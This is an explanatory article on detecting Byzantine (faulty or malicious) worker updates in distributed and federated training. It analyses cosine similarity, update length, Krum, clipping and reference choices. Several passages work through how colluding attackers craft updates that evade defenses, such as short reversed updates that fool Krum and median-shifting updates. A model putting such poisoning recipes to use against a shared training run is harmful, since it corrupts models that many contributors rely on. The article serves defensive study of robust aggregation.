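# Cosine similarity and L2 norm as signals for detecting Byzantine updates in distributed gradient descent

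## Distributed gradient descent and workers that send false updates

Distributed gradient descent trains one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine, called a worker, uses its own data to calculate a change to the model, called an update, and sends it to a central server. The server combines the updates and changes the model accordingly. It receives only the updates, not the calculations behind them, so a broken or hostile worker can submit any numbers. Many methods for catching such submissions rely on an update's length, which is its L2 norm, and its direction, which the server judges by cosine similarity to a reference vector.

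### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, then recalculates the gradient and repeats the step.

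In the distributed version, a round begins when the server sends the current weights w to n workers. Worker i draws some examples at random from its data (a mini-batch), computes the gradient of the loss on them and returns that gradient as its update uᵢ. The server averages the updates and takes one step:

w_new = w − η · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The next round starts from w_new. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns the received updates into a single step, and the usual one is the plain average.

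Federated learning adapts this scheme to data that must stay where they are, such as on people's phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Phones compute quickly but upload slowly, so each worker takes several gradient steps on its own data before it sends an update. The update is the total change in the model's weights over those steps, so the server adds it to the model, whereas it would subtract a gradient. Only a random fraction of the workers takes part in each round, and the server weights each update by the number of examples used to compute it.

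The data also differ from worker to worker. Randomly assigning the examples to workers would give every worker data from the same distribution. Such data are called IID (independent and identically distributed). But one person's typing is not a random sample of everyone's typing, so typing data split by person are non-IID. McMahan and colleagues write that the loss on one worker's data can then be "an arbitrarily bad approximation" to the loss over all workers' data.

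Some recent training runs accept workers whom nobody has vetted. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Workers joined and left freely, and each took 30 local steps per round. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run, also open to anyone, in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. That system splits the model among the machines, so its workers do not each compute a full update, but its operators must still decide which workers to trust.

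### Byzantine workers

The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 allegory in distributed computing about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine worker may send any vector, through fault or malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays, biased local data and deliberate attack among the causes. The definition places no limits on a worker's behaviour because, as Liu (2021) explains in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, the trusted parts of a system often cannot predict what the faulty parts will do. An honest worker follows the protocol, even if its update is noisy or unusual.

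Theorists usually assume a powerful attacker. A defence that works against such an attacker also works against weaker ones. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes an aggregation rule, assumes that the Byzantine workers know the server's rule and the honest workers' updates, and that they plan their attack together. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) assumes they have access to all information that passes between honest workers and the server. It distinguishes this threat from data poisoning, in which a misbehaving worker corrupts its training data but follows the protocol when computing its update.

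Real attackers may not know so much. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that an attacker who wants to see the honest updates before sending its own must wait for the slowest honest worker, and so risks missing the round's deadline.

Most papers also assume that the f Byzantine workers form a minority, f < n/2. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that any defence that relies on the majority needs this assumption, because a malicious majority could itself define what counts as normal. Experiments often use Byzantine shares close to that limit. Chen and colleagues find that some attacks need 20% to 50% of the workers to stay effective, and they consider such shares unrealistic where the server picks workers at random. If the server picks 10 of 100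 workers in each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of the ten places. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) had similarly pointed out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so a 25% share means 250 million phones.

Those estimates apply to an attacker who must break into other people's devices. In an open training run, an attacker can sign up as many workers as they can afford hardware for. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to provide at least eight data-centre graphics processors, which makes each extra identity expensive.

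Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general. A backdoor attack aims to add a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, an image classifier might mislabel cars photographed against a striped background but classify every other picture correctly. The server can detect a successful untargeted attack by measuring accuracy on ordinary test data, but this gives it almost no information about a backdoor. Chen and colleagues use "Byzantine attack" only for the untargeted kind, although a Byzantine worker in the general sense can attempt either.

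### Why plain averaging fails

A single Byzantine worker can dictate the average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up. For the plain average the proof takes one line. Let U be any vector that the attacker wants the server to obtain. Setting the average equal to U and solving for the last worker's update gives

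uₙ = n · U − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ₋₁)

Suppose four workers, one of them an attacker, train a model with two parameters. The three honest workers send (3, 4), (4, 3) and (2, 5), whose sum is (9, 12) and whose average is (3, 4). The attacker wants the server to obtain the opposite, (−3, −4), so that the model gets worse. Using the formula, it sends 4 · (−3, −4) − (9, 12) = (−21, −28). The server averages the four updates and obtains (−3, −4). Weighting the updates by dataset size would not prevent this, because the attacker can divide by its own weight in the same calculation.

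The false update in this example is seven times as long as the honest average and points in the opposite direction. A lone attacker among n workers must send −(2n − 1) times the honest average to reverse the overall average. With a thousand workers, that vector is almost two thousand times as long as the others. Attackers who collude can each send a shorter vector. If f attackers contribute equally, each sends −(2n/f − 1) times the honest average, which is a factor of 19 if they make up a tenth of the workers and 4 if they make up two fifths.

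Averaging is still the norm in practice. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated-learning platforms and found a robust aggregation rule in only three. Shejwalkar and colleagues offered a reason why operators might avoid serious harm without one. Their 2021 experiments simulated large populations in which one worker in ten thousand sent manipulated updates and the server used the plain average. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

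They read these results as evidence of robustness, though ten points is a large loss for so few attackers to cause. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which concerns rounds that include a Byzantine worker. If one worker in 10,000 is Byzantine and the server draws 100 workers per round, about 99% of rounds have no attacker, and training in those rounds can repair some of the damage.

### Length and cosine similarity

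The length, or L2 norm, of an update u is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, written ‖u‖. For (3, 4) it is √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … ) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

In this formula the subscripts number the coordinates of a vector, not the workers. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite vectors. Against (3, 4), the vector (4, −3) scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Doubling a vector doubles its length and leaves its cosine similarity unchanged. For the four updates above, with the honest average (3, 4) as the reference, the numbers are:

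| Update | Length | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), honest | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3), honest | 5.00 | 0.96 |
| (2, 5), honest | 5.39 | 0.97 |
| (−21, −28), Byzantine | 35.00 | −1.00 |

A real server cannot use this reference, since it would have to know already which workers are honest.

### Filtering, clipping and reduced weight

Once an update looks suspicious, the server can filter it (leave it out), shorten it or give it less weight. In the example, filtering the false update restores the honest average (3, 4). But if the server filters out an honest worker's update by mistake, the model learns nothing from that worker's data in that round.

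Clipping shortens an update to a maximum length τ and keeps its direction. An update with ‖u‖ > τ becomes (τ/‖u‖) · u, and shorter ones stay unchanged. With τ = 7, the false update shrinks to (−4.2, −5.6), the honest ones stay the same, and the average of all four becomes (1.2, 1.6). This step points in the right direction, but its length is 2 instead of 5. Clipping doesn't require identifying the Byzantine workers. It limits each worker's contribution to the average to a length of τ/n, though the false update can still pull the average backwards within that limit.

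Normalising rescales every update to the same length, so unlike clipping it also lengthens short updates. Lidin and colleagues rescaled submissions relative to their median length to prevent one abnormally long update from dominating a round.

A weighted average can reduce the influence of a suspicious update. If the false update gets a tenth of the weight of the others, the result is roughly (2.2, 3.0), close to the honest average. The theorem of Blanchard and colleagues still applies, because an attacker who knows that its weight is fixed at a tenth can send a vector ten times as long. The weight therefore has to depend on the update itself. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals* derives a trust score from statistics of the compressed updates, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) treats the weights as quantities to learn. A weight of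 zero filters out the update, and Blanchard and colleagues note that the server can assign it only if it can detect which worker is Byzantine.

### Why detection is more than the removal of outliers

One obvious idea is to trust the update that lies closest to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding workers can defeat it. Suppose that updates are single numbers, that five honest workers all send 1, and that the server picks the submission with the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest. One Byzantine worker sends 100. Its partner sends 17.5, which is exactly the average of all seven submissions. The sum for 17.5 is about 8,168 and the sum for 1 is about 10,073, so the server picks 17.5. The blatant outlier has served only to make its partner look central. (Their own rule, Krum, counts only each update's nearest neighbours.)

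Unlike the honest workers in that example, real ones never agree perfectly. Each computes its gradient on a random mini-batch, and the resulting noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Federated workers also do different amounts of local training, depending on their data and hardware, which changes how far their weights move.

Non-IID data add differences between updates that a larger batch does not remove. *ByzFL* (2025), a paper on a software library for testing robust aggregation, notes that even honest updates may diverge substantially when the data are highly non-IID. The mix of data can also shift over time. McMahan and colleagues mention that speakers of American and British English are likely to plug in their phones at different hours, so an update that looks typical at one hour may look odd at another.

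According to *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), most leading aggregation rules keep the aggregate within a distance of the honest average set by the largest deviation among the honest updates. The more the honest updates differ, the weaker this guarantee is and the more easily a false update can pass as an unusual honest one.

Liu describes a proof by Su and Vaidya that no algorithm can, in general, find the model that minimises the average loss of the honest workers when up to f others are Byzantine. For convex losses in one variable, an algorithm can minimise some weighted average of the honest losses, but it can guarantee a substantial weight to only h − f of the h honest workers. With eight honest workers and two Byzantine ones, only six are guaranteed a substantial weight, and the other two honest workers may get almost none. The impossibility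 can be avoided if the honest workers' losses are redundant, meaning that they are related closely enough for the other workers' updates to make up for one that the server discounts.

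## Why length and direction are measured separately

Each round of training should lower the loss. Whether it does depends on the length and direction of the aggregated update, and a Byzantine update can distort either one. A standard inequality from optimisation theory shows how length and direction together affect the loss.

### The descent inequality

Let F be the loss, g its true gradient at the current weights w, and a the aggregate, so that the server moves the weights to w − ηa. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that when the weights move a distance s, the gradient changes by at most L · s for some constant L. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) derives from this a limit on the change in loss:

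F(w − ηa) − F(w) ≤ −η · ⟨g, a⟩ + (L/2) · η² · ‖a‖²

Here ⟨g, a⟩ is the inner product. The first term on the right is the change that the slope at w predicts. The second term allows for changes in the slope along the way and grows with the square of the distance moved.

The inner product equals ‖g‖ · ‖a‖ · cos(g, a). With that substitution, the right-hand side is negative, and the loss is certain to fall, exactly when

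η · L · ‖a‖ < 2 · ‖g‖ · cos(g, a)

An attacker can break this condition by making the aggregate too long, which raises the left side, or by turning it away from the gradient, which lowers the right side. Excess length is easier to repair, because a smaller learning rate or a shorter aggregate restores the condition as long as the cosine between the aggregate and the gradient is positive. If the cosine is zero or negative, no learning rate can restore the condition.

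Convergence proofs for noisy gradients place separate conditions on an update's inner product with the true gradient g and on its length. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* requires the expected update's inner product with g to be at least a fixed fraction of ‖g‖², and it limits the update's expected length and variance separately. Blanchard and colleagues define a Byzantine-resilient aggregation rule with two similar conditions, one on the inner product between the expected aggregate and the true gradient, and one that relates the aggregate's length to the lengths of honest updates. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a server has to consider both direction and length because an attacker can manipulate both.

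### Three false updates

Suppose the true gradient g is (1, 0) and nine honest workers send this vector. A tenth worker sends (−20, 0), (−1, 0) or (10, 17.3), and the server takes the plain average, a. The learning rate is 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant of the loss. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this rate guarantees the most progress when the server has the exact gradient. At this rate, the change in loss is at most (‖a‖²/2 − ⟨g, a⟩)/L.

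Suppose also that a length test rejects any update longer than 2, and a direction test rejects any update whose cosine similarity to (1, 0) is zero or negative. The direction test then accepts any update that points less than 90 degrees away from (1, 0).

| Tenth update | Length | Cosine | Average of all ten | Limit on change in loss | Length test | Direction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 1 | 1.0 | (1, 0) | −0.50/L | passes | passes |
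| (−20, 0) | 20 | −1.0 | (−1.1, 0) | +1.71/L | fails | fails |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −1.0 | (0.8, 0) | −0.48/L | passes | fails |
| (10, 17.3) | 20 | 0.5 | (1.9, 1.73) | +1.40/L | fails | passes |

A positive limit means only that the loss may rise. But for the bowl-shaped loss F(w) = (L/2) · ‖w‖², the inequality becomes an equality, so the loss changes by exactly the amounts in the table.

The update (−20, 0) reverses the average. With (10, 17.3), the average points within about 42 degrees of the gradient but is 2.6 times as long as the gradient, so the step overshoots. The same average would lower the loss if the learning rate were below about 0.57/L. The short reversed update, (−1, 0), barely slows training when one worker sends it. If four of the ten workers send it, the average shrinks to (0.2, 0) and the guaranteed fall in the loss drops from 0.50/L to 0.18/L, even though all four updates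 have an ordinary length.

Clipping every update to length 1 would turn (10, 17.3) into about (0.5, 0.87), and the guaranteed fall would return to 0.495/L. It would also turn (−20, 0) into (−1, 0), which is already in the table.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) divides backdoored models into those that stand out by angle, those that stand out by length, and those that stand out in neither. Colluding workers who each shift their updates slightly can also pass both angle and length tests.

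### What Euclidean distance mixes together

Many aggregation rules compare updates by a single number, the Euclidean distance ‖u − v‖. Its square expands into

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 · ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(u, v)

so a large distance can come from a difference in length, a difference in direction, or both. The vectors (−1, 0) and (3, 0) both lie at distance 2 from the honest (1, 0), although one points backwards and the other is merely too long.

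At a learning rate of 1/L, this confusion does no harm if the server can measure distance from the true gradient g. The upper bound on the change in loss is then (‖a − g‖² − ‖g‖²)/(2L), which depends on the aggregate a only through that distance. The bound is −0.48/L whether the tenth worker sends (−1, 0) or (3, 0). At a tenth of that learning rate, the bound is −0.077/L with (−1, 0) and −0.113/L with (3, 0), the latter a larger guaranteed decrease than the −0.095/L from ten honest workers. How much length should count relative to direction therefore depends on the learning rate, but Euclidean distance weights them the same way at every learning rate.

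If one vector is much longer than the other, the distance between them depends mostly on its length. For example, a vector of length 20 is between 19 and 21 away from (1, 0) whichever way it points. If both vectors have the same length r, their squared distance is 2r² · (1 − cos(u, v)), so ranking updates by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso et al., 2025) relies on this equivalence to replace one measure with the other.

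*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) describes a detector that uses cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) to measure direction and Euclidean distance to measure magnitude. Cosine distance ignores length, but Euclidean distance depends on both length and direction. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal lengths but lie 1.41 apart. To isolate differences in length, a detector has to compare the two vectors' norms, ‖u‖ and ‖v‖.

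### Krum

Krum is the standard rule based on Euclidean distance, and it remains a common baseline in experiments. For n workers, of whom at most f are Byzantine, the server sums the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the lowest total as the whole aggregate. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a variant that repeats the selection and averages the selected updates.

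Counting only the nearest neighbours defeats the earlier pair of colluders, who sent 100 and 17.5 while the five honest workers each sent 1. With n = 7 and f = 2, each update's score counts its three nearest neighbours. An update of 1 scores zero and the update of 17.5 scores 3 × 16.5², or about 817, so the server picks 1.

Krum comes with a guarantee, which Blanchard and colleagues prove for n > 2f + 2 and IID data. The vector it selects lies, in expectation, within a certain radius of the true gradient. The radius is the typical length of the noise in an honest update times a constant that depends on n and f. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes this constant as

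κ = √( 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

When the radius is smaller than ‖g‖, every vector within that distance of g makes an acute angle with it, so closeness also ensures a useful direction. A radius larger than ‖g‖ also admits the zero vector and some vectors that point backwards. For ten workers with one attacker, κ is about 4.8, so the guarantee requires noise shorter than about a fifth of the gradient. For 25 workers with 11 attackers, κ is about 59, and the noise must be shorter than about 1/59 of the gradient.

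In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) attacked Krum with updates that are close to the honest ones but point the wrong way. In their one-dimensional example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. Each attacker scores 0.0244, because two of its neighbours are the other attackers, at distance zero, and the other two are the nearby values 0 and 0.02. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1 and the step goes the wrong way. Had the attackers sent −10, their scores would have been about 200 and Krum would have selected the honest 0.14.

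Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine. The attackers sent the honest average multiplied by −ε. Krum failed for small values of ε and even for ε = 1, but it withstood the attack when ε was large. According to Xie and colleagues, the original tests of Krum missed this weakness because they used a reversed vector scaled to a large length. The result is compatible with Krum's guarantee, which holds only under a condition on the noise that becomes harder to meet as training converges and the gradient shrinks.

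*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) tested both versions of the attack against rules that use different measures. Five of the 20 workers were Byzantine, and the data were IID. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with 50 local training steps per round. The two clustering rules group updates by cosine similarity, and one clips the updates first.

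| Rule | No attack | Short reversed updates (ε = 0.5) | Long reversed updates (ε = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80.2% | 76.2% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 54.5% | 72.3% |
| Clustering by cosine | 80.2% | 77.7% | 10.0% |
| Clustering by cosine, with clipping | 79.7% | 78.8% | 78.4% |

Random guessing would score 10%. Krum is unaffected by the long attack but loses more than 17 points under the short one, while the undefended average loses only four. Clustering by cosine similarity alone does no better than the plain average against long updates, but adding clipping fixes this. The contrast is less clear when workers send single gradients. In that setting, Krum fell from 67.5% to 58.2% under the short attack and to 50.6% under the long one.

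García-Márquez and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance in Krum and clipped every update to the median length. Without the clipping, they explain, two updates of drastically different lengths could count as similar, and the rule could select one long enough to ruin the model. When attackers trained on randomly relabelled examples, average accuracy on a non-IID set of celebrity photographs rose from 72.3% with ordinary Krum to 85.7% with the cosine version. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 83.6% to 83.8%.

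The gain on the photographs was just as large without any attackers (72.4% to 87.0%), so most of it probably comes from choosing a better honest update rather than from catching false ones. Clipping to the median shortens only the longer half of the updates, so the lengths still differ and the theoretical equivalence between the two measures holds only approximately in these tests.

### A model of noisy honest updates

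The three-update example assumed that honest workers agree exactly. A more realistic model, still a simple one, treats each honest update as the shared gradient plus independent noise:

uᵢ = g + zᵢ, with ‖g‖ = 1 and ‖zᵢ‖ = 3

In a high-dimensional space, two independent random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If the noise spreads evenly over d dimensions, its cosine similarity to any fixed vector is typically around 1/√d, or 0.001 for a model with a million weights. The inner products of zᵢ with g and with another worker's noise zⱼ are then close to zero, so by the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of a sum of these vectors is approximately the sum of their squared lengths.

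- An honest update has squared length 1² + 3² = 10, so its length is √10, about 3.16.
- Its inner product with the true gradient is ⟨g + zᵢ, g⟩ ≈ 1, so its cosine similarity to the gradient is 1/3.16, about 0.32. That corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees.
- The inner product of two honest updates is about ⟨g, g⟩ = 1, because only the shared part survives. Their cosine similarity is 1/(3.16 × 3.16) = 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees.

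Nine tenths of an honest update's squared length is noise, so length depends as much on batch size as on honesty. A worker that uses four times as many examples as the others halves its noise from 3 to 1.5. Its update is the most accurate of all, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the gradient, but its length of only 1.8 makes it look abnormally short.

The model also explains the odd preference that Xie and colleagues found in Krum. The squared distance between two honest updates is 3² + 3² = 18, since the shared gradient cancels and both noise terms remain. Suppose that one of ten workers is Byzantine, knows g and sends −g. Its squared distance to each honest update is 2² + 3² = 13. The reversed vector is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to one another, because it has no noise. With seven counted neighbours, its Krum score is 7 × 13 = 91, against 13 + 6 × 18 =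 121 for an honest worker. Krum selects the lowest score, so the server steps in exactly the wrong direction. If the attacker sends −10g instead, its score rises to 910, and Krum selects an honest update with a score of 126.

This attacker's update is unusual in both length and direction when the two are measured separately. Its length is 1, while honest updates have length 3.16. Its cosine similarity to honest updates is −0.32, while honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1 to one another. Krum combines length and direction into one distance, and the update's lack of noise reduces that distance more than its wrong direction increases it.

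For ten workers with one attacker, Krum's guarantee would require the noise to fall from 3 to about 0.21, which takes batches roughly 200 times as large. The requirement becomes stricter late in training. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that honest updates shrink towards pure noise as the model converges, and that an attacker's update of the same length is then about as far from them as they are from one another. The paper attributes this to the updates becoming very small, but the gradient must also shrink relative to the noise, because rescaling every update by the same factor leaves the ranking of distances unchanged.

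One response is to make the honest updates less noisy before any comparison. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) does this with SAGA, which reduces the random error in each gradient. It notes that the same attacks do less harm to a robust aggregate when honest gradients vary less.

### Low cosines among honest workers

Measured updates are sometimes even less alike than the model assumes. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) trained a next-word predictor on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, with data from about 342,000 users and 50 workers per round. Honest updates were on average almost perpendicular to one another, so the length of their average shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of workers, as it would for pure noise. In the model above, the length would level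 off beyond about nine workers, where the shared gradient starts to dominate the average. The cosine similarity between the forum users' updates was therefore probably below 0.1.

More local training on similar data makes workers' updates point in more similar directions. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* found nearly identical directions among workers that took 50 local steps on IID data. The noise model predicts a similar result. If the gradient stays roughly constant, averaging 50 batches cuts the noise from 3 to 0.42 and raises the cosine similarity between workers to about 0.85. In the study, directions were less similar with non-IID data. When workers sent single gradients, their pairwise similarities varied widely, and many were negative even with IID data.

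Those negative values don't fit the model. With evenly spread noise and a million weights, honest similarities would cluster tightly around 0.1, and a server could easily tell them from the −0.1 of a reversed honest update. Real noise is evidently not spread that evenly, and a rule that rejects every negative pairwise cosine would reject honest workers.

A worker's update can drift away from the direction of that worker's own gradient. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) reports the median cosine similarity between update and gradient for two ways of dividing CIFAR-10 among workers. Between the first round and the sixtieth, it fell from 0.66 to 0.38 with one division and from 0.85 to 0.28 with the other.

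A low cosine is therefore normal when gradients are noisy, so a threshold that sounds lenient may be far too strict. Under the noise model, a server that knew the true gradient and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 would reject every honest update but accept (10, 17.3).

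## Choosing the vector to measure and the reference to compare it with

A real server never has the true gradient, so it must compare updates with some other vector. It must also decide which of a worker's submitted numbers to measure.

### Gradients, weight changes and full weights

When a worker takes several local steps of plain gradient descent per round, the weight change it sends is −η times the sum of the gradients it computed, where η is the learning rate. The length of this change therefore grows with η and the number of steps. Before comparing it with a gradient, the server has to flip its sign and correct its length for both factors.

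The direction also drifts, because the later gradients come from weights that have already moved. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, derive a limit on this drift. Over E steps of plain gradient descent, the average gradient differs from the gradient at the start by at most

L · η · G · (E − 1) / 2

where L is the smoothness constant and G is an upper limit on the gradient's length. One step gives no drift. With 50 steps and a learning rate of 0.01/L, the drift can reach a quarter of G. On the other hand, many steps average out mini-batch noise, as does momentum, a running average of a worker's gradients over several rounds.

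Some systems have workers send their whole trained model, and a detector that measures this vector directly can barely see direction. Suppose the current model w has length 100 and two workers change it by u and −u, where u has length 1 and lies at right angles to w. As updates, the two have a cosine similarity of −1. As full weights, they have

cos(w + u, w − u) = (100² − 1²) / (100² + 1²) = 9,999 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9998

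Two workers who send w + u and w + 3u agree perfectly on direction, yet their cosine is also 0.9998. For short updates at right angles to w,

1 − cos(w + u, w + v) ≈ ‖u − v‖² / (2 · ‖w‖²)

so the cosine between full weights is really a measure of the Euclidean distance between the updates, and it mixes length with direction in the same way. Length is just as hard to see. An update of length 20 instead of 1 changes the length of the full model only from 100.005 to 101.98.

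Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless define cosine distance on full weight vectors in FLAME. FLAME's detector groups models by their relative distances, so it can still use very small differences, which a fixed cosine threshold could not. The server can compare updates instead, because it sent out w and can recover each update with one subtraction per weight.

### Measuring only some of the parameters

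A server can also measure part of an update, for example one layer at a time. FedLNS measures only the normalisation layers of a language model. These layers rescale the signals that pass between the other layers, using trainable scaling factors and, in some designs, offsets. In a model of width 256, a normalisation layer has at most 512 trainable parameters, while a square weight matrix has 65,536.

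Li and colleagues compare only the normalisation parameters because processing complete updates takes a lot of computation when a model has billions of weights, and because the ordinary variation between honest workers across so many dimensions can hide a malicious change. They also show that, to first order, changes in the normalisation parameters contribute directly to the model's preference for one token over another. But their formula treats all other parameters in the same way, so it does not show that normalisation layers reveal more than another subset would.

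The method uses neither cosine similarity nor the L2 norm:

1. The server subtracts the old normalisation parameters from each worker's new ones and stores the result, replacing that worker's previous entry.
2. For every coordinate, it computes the median of all stored entries and the median absolute deviation from it, a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort.
3. It expresses each current worker's change as a number of deviations from the median. The worker's score is the median size of these numbers.
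4. It fits the current workers with one bell-shaped cluster and then with two, and a statistical criterion chooses between the fits. If one cluster is enough, the server keeps everyone. Otherwise it keeps the cluster with the lower scores.
5. It averages the complete updates of the workers it kept.

The experiments used 200 workers, 20 of which took part in each round, to train small models from scratch. Malicious workers replaced every target token with a random one. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) when 40% of the workers were malicious, and compares it with the best of six other rules, including FLAME, clipping and Krum's averaging variant.

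| Model and text | Data | FedLNS | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, WikiText | IID | 1,282 | 1,450 |
| GPT-style, WikiText | non-IID | 1,287 | 1,580 |
| BERT-style, Tiny Shakespeare | IID | 698 | 726 |
| BERT-style, Tiny Shakespeare | non-IID | 658 | 732 |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | IID | 217 | 229 |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | non-IID | 220 | 233 |

On WikiText with IID data, perplexity under FedLNS rose by 2.8% as the share of malicious clients went from zero to 40%, compared with 28% under plain averaging. All of these models are weak, since a perplexity of 1,282 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 1,282 tokens. The paper's ablations vary the stored history and the clustering but not the choice of parameters, so the normalisation layers may contribute less to this result than those other parts.

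Li and colleagues assume that attackers do not shape their normalisation changes to look honest, so they do not cover Byzantine workers in general. A Byzantine worker could copy honest values into the few parameters the server checks and put anything into the rest. The server then takes a plain average of the full updates, and a single worker can control that average.

### Five possible references

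The first column below lists the main candidates for a reference. The costs count multiplications or comparisons for n workers and d measured parameters.

| Reference | Cost per round | How Byzantine workers can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Server's own update on clean data | about n · d, plus the server's training | Only by tampering with the data |
| Previous aggregate | about n · d | Through any false update accepted last round |
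| Coordinate-wise median | about n · d | By shifting the middle value of each coordinate |
| Median of pairwise similarities | about n² · d / 2 | By resembling more than half of the other updates |
| All pairs, followed by clustering | about n² · d / 2 | By joining the honest cluster or forming a larger one |

With 32 workers and 11 million parameters, comparing every update with one reference takes about 350 million multiplications, while comparing all 496 pairs of updates takes about 5.5 billion.

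FLTrust uses the first option, computing its reference from a small root dataset. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) object that a server may have no data that represent all the workers. They propose two substitutes: the previous aggregate, or the median of an update's similarities to all the other updates.

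Using the previous aggregate as the reference requires no extra work, but workers can recover it by subtracting the old model from the new one they receive each round. This reference also carries errors into the next round. If attackers reverse the aggregate once, a test that rejects negative cosines will then tend to reject honest updates and accept reversed ones.

A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. A few extreme values barely move it, but attackers can shift it further when honest values are noisy. In the earlier noise model, the gradient g has length 1 and the noise has length 3. With many workers, bell-shaped noise and gradient coordinates of equal size, the honest values in each coordinate scatter around the true one with a standard deviation three times its size. If a quarter of the workers send −3g, whose length of 3 is close to the honest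 3.16, the median moves toward them until only a third of the honest values lie on their side of it. That point is 0.43 standard deviations from the honest mean, so the median is about (1 − 0.43 × 3)g = −0.29g, which points opposite to g. Attackers have a cosine of 1 with this median, and honest workers have about −0.32.

FedLNS also depends on a coordinate-wise median, but takes it over stored entries from many rounds. The server adds each round's entries before it screens them, so malicious ones enter the history too. A larger history makes a malicious majority less likely. If 40% of 200 workers are malicious, a random 20 of them contain a malicious majority about 12% of the time, and a random 100 about 0.1% of the time. In tests with IID data and 40% malicious workers, Li and colleagues compared screening from the first round with waiting until the server had seen 150 workers. Waiting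 lowered perplexity over the first ten rounds of actual training by between 11% and 75%, depending on the model. It also delays training, because the model does not change until screening starts. Stored entries also become outdated. With a tenth of the workers taking part each round, the average entry is about nine rounds old and describes a change to an earlier model.

Pairwise similarities need no reference vector, but an attacker who sees the honest updates can exploit the noise in them. Suppose that eight of ten workers are honest and that their updates have a cosine of 0.1 to one another. The two attackers average the eight honest updates, subtract 1.5g, where g is the true gradient, and both send the result. This leaves −0.5g plus the average of the honest workers' noise. Each honest worker's noise makes up an eighth of that average, so the false update has a cosine of about 0.17 to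 each honest update. The median of pairwise similarities therefore ranks the attackers above every honest worker, although their cosine to the true gradient is −0.43. The attack weakens as the number of honest workers grows, because averaging more updates leaves less noise.

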